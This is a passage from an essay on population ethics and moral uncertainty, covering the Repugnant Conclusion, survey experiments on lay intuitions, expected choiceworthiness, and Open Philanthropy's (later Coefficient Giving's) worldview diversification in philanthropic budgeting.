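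He also suspects that four biases affect people's intuitions here. People may ask which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many others get to live. They feel little difference between a million and a billion. They also underestimate how small quantities add up. For example, most guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be under a hundred feet thick, when it would be about 18 million miles thick. Finally, it is easy to mistake a life at welfare level 2 for one at −1.

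The biases about numbers may explain less than Huemer thinks. Dividing his populations by a million leaves a choice between one person at welfare level 100 and a hundred people at level 3, which is easy to picture. If someone still prefers the single happy life, the size of the numbers can't explain that preference, although the other two biases could still influence it.

### Keeping the verdict

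The blogger Scott Alexander rejected the Repugnant Conclusion after encountering it in *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book about helping future generations. He was surer that the conclusion was bad than that every step leading to it was valid, and wrote, "I will reject whatever I need to reject to avoid ending up there". He did not know which premise was false, and he even defended the equalising step. He argued that if ten billion people were at a welfare level of 95, nobody would want to move half of them up to 100 and half down to 80.

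Alexander follows strange arguments when they depend on facts, such as whether animals can suffer. But he doubts that there are moral facts, and he sees moral philosophy as finding out which of one's intuitions survive argument. He estimates from surveys that about a tenth of people have lives not worth living, so he thinks a typical resident of Z might live like an American on $15,000 a year rather than in misery. He is still repelled by the idea of lowering everyone's standard of living just to fit more people in.

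Rejecting an argument without finding the flaw can be reasonable. As Huemer grants, we know that things move even if we can't solve Zeno's paradoxes. But it does limit the credences a person can have. Let b, e and t be her credences in benign addition, the equalising step and transitivity. Because the three premises entail the Repugnant Conclusion (RC), it can be false only if at least one of them is, so

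P(RC is false) ≤ (1 − b) + (1 − e) + (1 − t)

Someone who is 95% sure of each premise can be at most 15% sure that the conclusion is false. Someone who is 90% sure that the conclusion is false, 95% sure of transitivity and 95% sure of the equalising step can be at most 20% sure of benign addition, which is very low for a principle about making everyone better off. Alexander tentatively suggests that it is wrong to create people with lives below zero but not wrong to leave happier people uncreated. This suggestion doesn't show what is wrong with benign addition, since A+ is still better for the original million.

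The inequality also lets a person start from the verdict and lower her confidence in the premises. People who find benign addition obvious may be thinking of a few newcomers, not 99 for every original inhabitant, just as people drawn to average utilitarianism were not thinking about hells. Still, being nearly certain that the Repugnant Conclusion is false seems to require much more doubt about the premises than most people have.

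In a 2021 joint statement in *Utilitas*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed on the more modest claim that entailing the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. Some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure or think its truth would matter little, and others think it makes no sense. Critics complained that the statement relied more on its signatories' authority than on argument. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, replied that joint statements about method are common in research. Nobody surveyed the field, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The statement also leaves open how much entailing the conclusion should count against a theory.

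### Experiments on lay intuitions

Huemer's claims about bias are partly testable. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online experiments and analysed answers from 4,191 Americans. In the experiment closest to the Repugnant Conclusion, which they did not test itself, 213 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with larger, less happy ones. Another 248 compared 1,000 people at −100 with larger populations who suffered less intensely. The researchers told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think long and hard. In the table, 7 means a firm preference for the civilisation with the better total, 1 means a firm preference for the one with the better average, and 4 means the two are equally good.

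| Larger civilisation | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at ±90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at ±70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at ±50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at ±50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at ±50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

On average, participants preferred a thousand people at 100 to a billion at 50, and making the larger population 10,000 times bigger hardly changed their answers. When the people were suffering, the same increase made a clear difference. In another experiment, with 789 participants, people preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. With unhappy people, their preference for the smaller population grew stronger as the numbers rose. Huemer's bias about large numbers would explain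 the first result, but a simple inability to grasp large numbers should have affected the answers about suffering too. Some participants worried about crowding, although the instructions ruled it out, and this may explain part of the difference between the happy and unhappy cases.

Reflection moved the answers in the table towards the total view by at most 0.7 points, and even the reflective group preferred the thousand very happy people to the billion at 50. Telling participants to think hard also falls well short of reflective equilibrium, which would have required them to consider arguments like Huemer's.

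An experiment with 482 people bears more directly on benign addition. Participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at level 10, where the two groups would never meet. Both the gut-reaction group (2.71) and the reflective group (3.39) preferred to leave the extra people out. The original people gained nothing from the addition, unlike in Huemer's case. Participants also preferred to add 1,000 people at −90 to a population at −100, which raises the average by creating people in agony. Yet when asked in general terms, they said that adding happy people is good even if they are less happy than average, and that adding unhappy people is bad even if they suffer less than average. Participants seem to have judged whole populations by their averages, which led them to verdicts that conflict with the general principles they accepted. This gives some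 support to Huemer, because the same habit would make Z look worse than A.

Participants' answers also depended on wording. They thought about 62% of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than nothing when happiness and suffering were described as equally intense, and about 76% when the suffering was described as resembling torture and the happiness as resembling falling in love. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a related finding that people asked about pushing a button to create a new world wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one.

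The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, commissioned two evaluations of the experiments, which David Reinstein summarises. Stijn Bruers suggested also asking how many unhappy people would make a world bad overall, because the way the question was framed might explain why participants appeared to give suffering extra weight. An anonymous reviewer objected that an average of conflicting moral positions may not match anyone's view. The reviewer also noted that in one experiment fewer than half the participants recognised that two populations had the same total happiness. Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none.

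Experiments like these can show that people's judgments shift with wording or contradict each other, which is a reason to give those judgments less weight. When two judgments conflict, though, the experiments can't determine which is true. Also, a philosopher who has thought about the question for years may not make the same mistakes as someone answering an online survey.

### When a small credence decides

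Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”* is a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. The utilitarian supposes there is a 1% chance of a future with a quintillion (10¹⁸) people if humanity avoids extinction. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then add 100 million lives in expectation. A donor who helped people alive today might, at best, prevent 10,000 early deaths.

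The non-utilitarian replies that bringing people into existence does not benefit them, and that adding people with good lives is neutral. But any future life might be so bad that the person would wish she had never existed. If bad lives count against a future but good lives do not count in its favor, extinction would be welcome, which neither version of Karnofsky believes. Alexander's tentative rule faces the same problem.

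The non-utilitarian then points out that the total view also has a *very* repugnant conclusion, since it ranks a quintillion people in horrible suffering, together with enough people whose lives are mediocre, above a quintillion flourishing people. The utilitarian accepts this as the least bad option. His opponent feels he has been talked into thinking there is no alternative, and he refuses to pick a theory, since preventing deaths and improving education are uncontroversially good. But a donor who funds only those causes still gives extra lives little weight in practice. Karnofsky sympathises with both sides. On these arguments alone, he would spend a chunk of $1 billion on reducing existential risk, but probably not most of it.

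Under expected-value reasoning, such a compromise is hard to maintain. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this reasoning increasingly favours the options that the total and critical-level views recommend, even for someone with little credence in those views. To illustrate with Karnofsky's figures, suppose a donor divides her credence between the total view, on which an extra life counts as much as a prevented death, and a neutral view, on which extra lives count for nothing. On the neutral view, the reduction in extinction risk is worth only about 80 lives in expectation among the 8 billion people alive today. If p is her credence in the total view, MEC favours reducing extinction risk once p × 100 million exceeds roughly 10,000. The threshold for p is therefore about 0.01%, so she would have to fund the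 extinction work even if she were 99.9% sure that extra lives are neutral.

This assumes that preventing a death matters equally on both views. If the donor thinks it matters 1,000 times as much on the neutral view, the threshold rises to about 9%, so the exchange rate she uses between the views could reverse her decision. But at any fixed exchange rate, the threshold becomes tiny if the future could contain enough people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more than 10⁴⁶ people could exist, counting digital people. With that figure, the threshold would be about one in 10²⁹ even at the 1,000-to-one rate.

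Philosophers also call this most extreme form of swamping *fanaticism*, and MacAskill and colleagues discuss it in their book. A defender of MEC can reply that the problem isn't specific to moral uncertainty, because expected utility theory also favours a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough benefit over a modest certain one. Capping the value of outcomes or ignoring tiny probabilities might help in both settings, but each has drawbacks. For example, a driver who ignored the tiny risk of each trip would never wear a seat belt, although the risk over a lifetime is considerable.

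The reply shows that the problem is general, but it doesn't show that the advice is sound. The charge is also weaker against someone with a credence of 10% in the total view than against someone with a credence of one in 10²⁹, though the first person may still be relying on a tiny chance that her donation prevents extinction. Another response uses Makins's 2025 formula, which lets the donor give the larger number less influence if she would not care 10,000 times as much about 100 million possible people as about 10,000 existing ones, even supposing the total view were true.

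A huge future also raises the stakes on some of the total view's rivals. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views, which treat suffering and happiness differently, can be unbounded. Suppose that one future life in a hundred is as bad as each of the other 99 is good. On the total view, every hundred lives are worth 98 good ones, while on a view that counts only suffering, they are as bad as one miserable life. A larger future raises the stakes on both views in the same proportion, so whether the donor should want it depends on her relative credence in the two views and on the exchange rate between them.

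## From moral credences to a philanthropic budget

A donor whose decision depends on her credence in a moral view could try to improve that credence before she spends anything. MacAskill and colleagues use the term *moral information* for anything that ought to change a person's moral beliefs, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. They value it as decision analysts value a weather forecast, by taking the expected choiceworthiness of the choice she would make with the information and subtracting that of the choice she would make without it.

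### What further reflection is worth

They imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million to give. She can fund the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, or campaigns that press companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. She believes the nets provide an extra year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years for the whole budget. Every $100 spent on the campaigns gives 3,800 hens a year outside a cage. She is 99% sure that this does no good, and has a credence of 1% that a cage-free year for one hen is worth 1/100 of a healthy human year. The campaigns would be worth 3.8 million healthy human years if the second view is right, but only 38,000 in expectation, so she funds the nets.

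Suppose she could find out for certain whether hens count. There is a 99% chance that the answer would not change her decision and a 1% chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years, so the answer is worth 37,000 years in expectation. Since the nets provide a year for $100, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer on top of the grant. If the money for the inquiry had to come out of the $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of the grant on it.

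Moral inquiry doesn't produce certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues also suppose that she consults the philosophical literature, where the majority opinion is right with some fixed probability. Even if that probability is 90%, most verdicts in favour of the hens would be mistaken, because she starts out so sure that hens do not count. She has a 0.9% chance of finding a correct verdict for the hens and a 9.9% chance of finding a mistaken one.

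| Reliability of the inquiry | Chance of a verdict for the hens | Her credence after that verdict | Value of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | about $299,000 |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | nothing |

The hens are the better choice only if her credence exceeds 100,000 / 3,800,000, or about 2.6%. At 70% reliability, even a favourable verdict leaves her credence below that threshold. She would fund the nets whatever she read, so the reading has no value for this decision. It starts to have value at a reliability of about 73%.

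If her starting credence were 3% instead of 1%, she would already favour the hens. Learning the answer for certain would then be worth 97,000 years, because it would very probably lead her to choose the nets instead.

The calculation also requires an estimate of how reliable moral inquiry is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest basing it on how often past study has changed one's mind and how much difference the changes made. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may only be a sign of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues reply that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

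The funder Open Philanthropy has tried to obtain this kind of information. It published a long report on which beings matter morally, but the report's author was not comfortable publishing even rough guesses about the relative moral weights of different animals. He did give probabilities that various species are conscious in a way he cares about. Those probabilities do not settle how much a hen counts, which the head of the foundation wanted to know.

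### Ten worldviews

MacAskill and colleagues chose credences that could have been a simplified version of those Open Philanthropy's leaders once held. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky compared the same two causes for Open Philanthropy, using estimates more favourable to the hens. He estimated that each dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages and made about two years of each hen's life 25% better. That comes to one hen-year for every cent, compared with one human year for every $100.

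If a hen-year matters as much as a human year, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If humans matter 100 times as much, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do none. (With a 1% credence that a hen-year is worth 1/100 of a human year, and 99% that it is worth nothing, the two causes would come out exactly equal.)

Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true moral weight of a hen would make the two causes about equally good, and that perfect insight would probably show one kind of giving to be far better than the others. He also thought a foundation had less reason than an investor to avoid risk, since it does not go bankrupt when a grant achieves nothing. Both points favour giving the whole budget to the cause that seems best.

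Open Philanthropy chose *worldview diversification* instead, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview a funder finds highly plausible. It uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable moral, factual and methodological beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

Karnofsky first argues for this policy from diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews and the money is divided into ten equal shares. One share does 5 units of good if it goes to the best worldview and 1 unit if it goes to any other. Giving each worldview one share yields 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving all ten shares to the best yields 2 × 5 = 10. If one share does k times as much good under the best worldview as under the others, spreading yields k + 9 and concentrating yields 2k, so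 concentrating does more good once k is greater than 9.

A funder can also divide the money unevenly. Suppose every tenfold increase in money doubles the good done, at any scale. When k is 5, the best division gives about 53% to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. When k is 10,000, each of the others gets about two dollars in every million, so diminishing returns would still justify diversification, but only by a negligible amount.

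Karnofsky grants that the argument probably fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better than the rest, and his own figures for hens and nets can produce a gap that large. But he doubts such figures, and once he allows for uncertainty about the whole method of estimating expected value, he tends to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable.

A footnote in the Open Philanthropy post illustrates how errors could narrow the gap between worldviews. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, actually produces 1,000 units of good per share, and another produces none. Spreading then yields at least 1,008 units, while concentrating on the apparent favourite yields about 208 in expectation. Each worldview's small chance of being the one that produces 1,000 units raises its expected value to about 100, so the favourite's original lead almost disappears.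 But this works only if the funder has no idea where the large error lies. If she thinks the hens are the most likely to produce the 1,000 units, the gap widens again.

### The veil of ignorance and option value

The case for diversifying despite a large gap depends on Karnofsky's other reasons. In one, he treats worldviews as people with different values who must agree how to use resources before knowing how much each will have. Behind this veil of ignorance, they might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the others will fund their most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By Karnofsky's figures, someone who keeps a tenth of her money for her own cause still achieves half of what she could have by spending it all there, and the others gain a great deal.

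Such a deal seems fair between people with different values, but it is less clear why it should bind a single funder who is unsure what to value. If her worldviews are rival guesses about what matters, there is no other party who loses out when she follows the best one. Karnofsky answers that some moral differences might survive any amount of learning and reflection, so that choosing a worldview means choosing which sort of people to identify with. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers will find this harder to accept than someone who thinks, like Gloor, that people must ultimately commit to certain values.

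Karnofsky also points to option value. A funder that employs specialists in several causes can move money quickly if its views change, and it can advise donors who do not share its best guess. This complements the argument about moral information, because a foundation that learns that hens matter can do little about it if nobody there can find good grants for them. However, option value supports keeping a small team in each cause more than giving each a large budget. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time specialist per cause, with part-time help from a few colleagues, and rapidly diminishing returns after that.

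### Buckets

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy set out a more detailed scheme. It first explained why it did not want to rank all grants on a single scale, partly because of the problem of intertheoretic comparison. A funder might think it equally likely that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and that it counts for nothing. Chickens will probably get most of the money if she holds the value of a human fixed across the two views, but humans will get it if she holds the value of a chicken fixed. Open Philanthropy found it more natural to hold the value of a human fixed but knew of no clear principle for choosing to do so.

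Some people leave animals out of their calculations because they distrust explicit guesses about moral weight. An expected-value calculation built from such guesses is hardly a fair way to assess that distrust.

Open Philanthropy therefore planned to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. One would aim at good long-term outcomes for civilisation, another at helping humans in the nearer term, and another at helping humans and animals in the nearer term. Several considerations would determine how much each received:

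- **Credence.** A worldview's share might reflect the probability that one would endorse it after an extensive process of reflection.
- **Value at stake.** A worldview with 20% credence might deserve more than its share if its opportunities would be 1,000 times as good as those of its rival. Open Philanthropy intended to compromise here, and not to let the larger number decide everything.
- **Fairness agreements.** Worldviews, imagined as separate agents, might have agreed in advance that the long-term bucket would get more if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be high, and less if it turned out to be low. The funder can honour that agreement now, although nobody made it.

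The first of these nearly treats a moral credence as the probability of reaching a particular reflective equilibrium. Staff would enter their own figures and discuss the differences, but the people behind Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, would make the final decision.

The organisation expected to recommend more than half of its capital for long-term causes. It also planned to reserve about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky admitted that he could not explain in a fully satisfying way why this mattered, but part of his reason was that an earlier version of himself would distrust a funder that gave nothing to plainly good causes.

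### Amending a principle or declining to follow it

Alexander Berger, now the organisation's chief executive, describes the policy as a refusal to commit everything to the internal logic of any one cause. A donor might be unsure whether a hen's day in a cage is about as bad as a human's or whether no number of hen-days matters at all. If she weights each view by its probability, she will probably give hens either her whole budget or none of it. Berger thinks both answers are misguided and wants to be able to commit part of the budget to a view without committing all of it.

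This looks like a case judgment that conflicts with a principle. Under reflective equilibrium, Berger can keep the judgment but then has to revise the principle. The new principle should explain why going all in is wrong and guide decisions in other cases. Abandoning a calculation whenever its answer seems extreme would only leave the funder with the old principle and a list of exceptions.

The 2018 scheme goes some way towards a real amendment. One of its arguments starts from a hypothetical funder who values a chicken's year at 0.5% of a human's, so that each dollar spent on cage-free campaigns does as much good as improving 5 human years. GiveWell's charities improve one human year for every $500. The funder then finds a neglected treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. At 2 years per dollar, the treatment is about 1,000 times as cost-effective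 as the usual human-centred grant, but only 40% as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns.

Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment anyway. It proposed that a funder should take an opportunity that is huge and unusual by one plausible worldview's standards if the cost is modest and ordinary by the standards of another. This principle gives verdicts about new cases. It also needs no exchange rate between humans and hens, because it compares opportunities only within each worldview. But the organisation admitted it was unclear how to apply the principle. The first few million dollars spent on almost any cause might count as an unusual opportunity.

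The advice for smaller donors fits the amended principle less well. Karnofsky did not think that someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year should diversify. This makes sense if the reason to diversify is diminishing returns, since a small donor never reaches them. If the reason is that no common scale exists for comparing worldviews, the size of the budget should make no difference, and someone with $100 could give $60 to one cause and $40 to another. A small donor has practical reasons not to split donations, such as the time it takes to research several causes, but these are not moral reasons for backing a single worldview.

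### Exchange rates between buckets

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows that fixed budgets for separate causes can leave both causes worse off than they need to be. Suppose a funder gives each cause the same amount every year. In the first year, the last million dollars for each cause buys 10,000 human years or 100 million hen-years. In the second year, opportunities for humans are worse and those for hens are better, so the last million buys 5,000 human years or 200 million hen-years. By leaving the budgets alone, the funder forgoes 10,000 hen-years for each human year at the margin in the first year and 40,000 in the second, even though the value of hens and humans has not changed.

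The inconsistency makes the funder's giving less effective. If she moved a million dollars from hens to humans in the first year and a million back in the second, she would gain 5,000 human years and 100 million hen-years in total, which is an improvement under both worldviews.

One alternative Sempere reviews is to keep the separate buckets but let them trade funding. The deals in Open Philanthropy's 2018 scheme could serve the same purpose. Trade requires some foresight, because the hens' bucket gives up money in the first year in return for a promise about the second. But where trade works, it removes the waste without anyone having to decide how many hens are worth one human.

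Trade between the buckets still leaves an exchange rate between human years and hen-years. Once the buckets have made every trade that benefits both, the last dollar buys human years and hen-years at the same ratio in both years, just as it would if a single donor had maximised a weighted sum of the two. The ratio now comes from bargaining and depends on how much money each bucket started with. Prices arise this way between people who disagree about what is valuable, and it may be the best anyone can do. But most of the moral judgement then lies in the initial division of money, which the funder still has to justify.

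### Methods that disagree

*We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (Davis, 2025) argues that nobody can be very confident about which method for combining moral views is best, so a funder cannot confidently settle the initial division by choosing one. Davis, who heads the research organisation Rethink Priorities, entered credences in various ethical theories into its *moral parliament* tool, which divides a budget among hypothetical projects. With the same moral and factual inputs, the choice of method could send at least 75% of the money to any one of global health, animal welfare or reducing catastrophic risks. Adding a tenth project, on less cruel pest control, substantially changed the results of one of these methods, the Borda method.

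Davis thinks the arguments for any one method are weak. As in population ethics, each side typically points to the other's strange implications, and people disagree about which are worst. He compares this to a long dispute between ten theories of the origin of life, with little prospect of decisive evidence. He thinks an outsider to such a dispute should not give her favourite theory much more than 10% credence, and even a specialist should not go much above 20%. He adds that effective altruists already distrust a single randomised trial, and that an argument for MEC is weaker evidence than such a trial.

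Even someone firmly committed to MEC would have a lot left to decide. Suppose she has a credence of 10% in contractualism, roughly the view that right acts are those nobody could reasonably object to, and 0.1% in a version that makes the same recommendations but multiplies the stakes by 100,000. Under MEC, the second version has 1,000 times as much influence as the first. This is another way MEC can lead to fanaticism, even without a vast future population.

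Some disagreement between methods is to be expected. The Borda rule ignores how much is at stake, so a funder whose theories supply that information has a reason to prefer MEC. The tool's results show that the choice of method matters greatly, not that every method is equally good. Someone could finish reflecting, reach stable credences in every moral theory she knows of, and still have three quite different budgets to choose from.

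Davis takes all this as evidence for diversifying, though he leaves the full argument for another occasion. He expects that someone unsure about both methods and theories would not strongly favour any of the three causes. That is plausible if she averages the budgets the methods produce. But averaging is also a method, and the arguments for it are no stronger than those for the others.

### Coefficient Giving

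In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its current explainer, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews, which centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The order of the arguments for diversification has changed since 2016. Diminishing returns now come second, and the organisation considers the most compelling argument to be that worldviews often share no scale, since they differ on what kind of thing matters as well as how much.

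It therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview. It accepts that this will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and describes the underlying philosophical claim as controversial. It says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews and might choose differently if one came to dominate.

This breaks with MEC more clearly than the 2016 post did, but the lack of a common scale does not by itself support dividing the money. Variance voting, which MacAskill and colleagues designed for theories with no common unit, would give the whole budget to the more credible of two worldviews if each dollar did as much good as the last. Dividing the budget in proportion to credence requires a further assumption, such as that each worldview is entitled to a share.

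That idea is easier to defend when the worldviews belong to different people, as they increasingly do. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 before the year ended. Its programmes are becoming funds that donors can join separately, so someone who cares only about animals can fund only that work.

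Within a single worldview, Coefficient Giving does use a common standard. It set its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations at an amount it thought would roughly equalise GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar and its own bar for global health and wellbeing. The allocation rose from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving had directed to them in the previous decade. It called this a one-off surge, driven mostly by growing expectations of future giving from Good Ventures and others. It also halved its bar for global health and wellbeing, from about 2,000 times the value of its benchmark cash gift to about 1,000 times. It follows from Karnofsky's first argument that a funder with more to spend has to accept weaker grants at the margin.

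The stated reason for the surge was more money, not a new view about how much health matters compared with animals or future generations. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announces substantially more giving in those areas too. While its total budget is growing this fast, the organisation can spend more under several worldviews at once and put off deciding which should get less.
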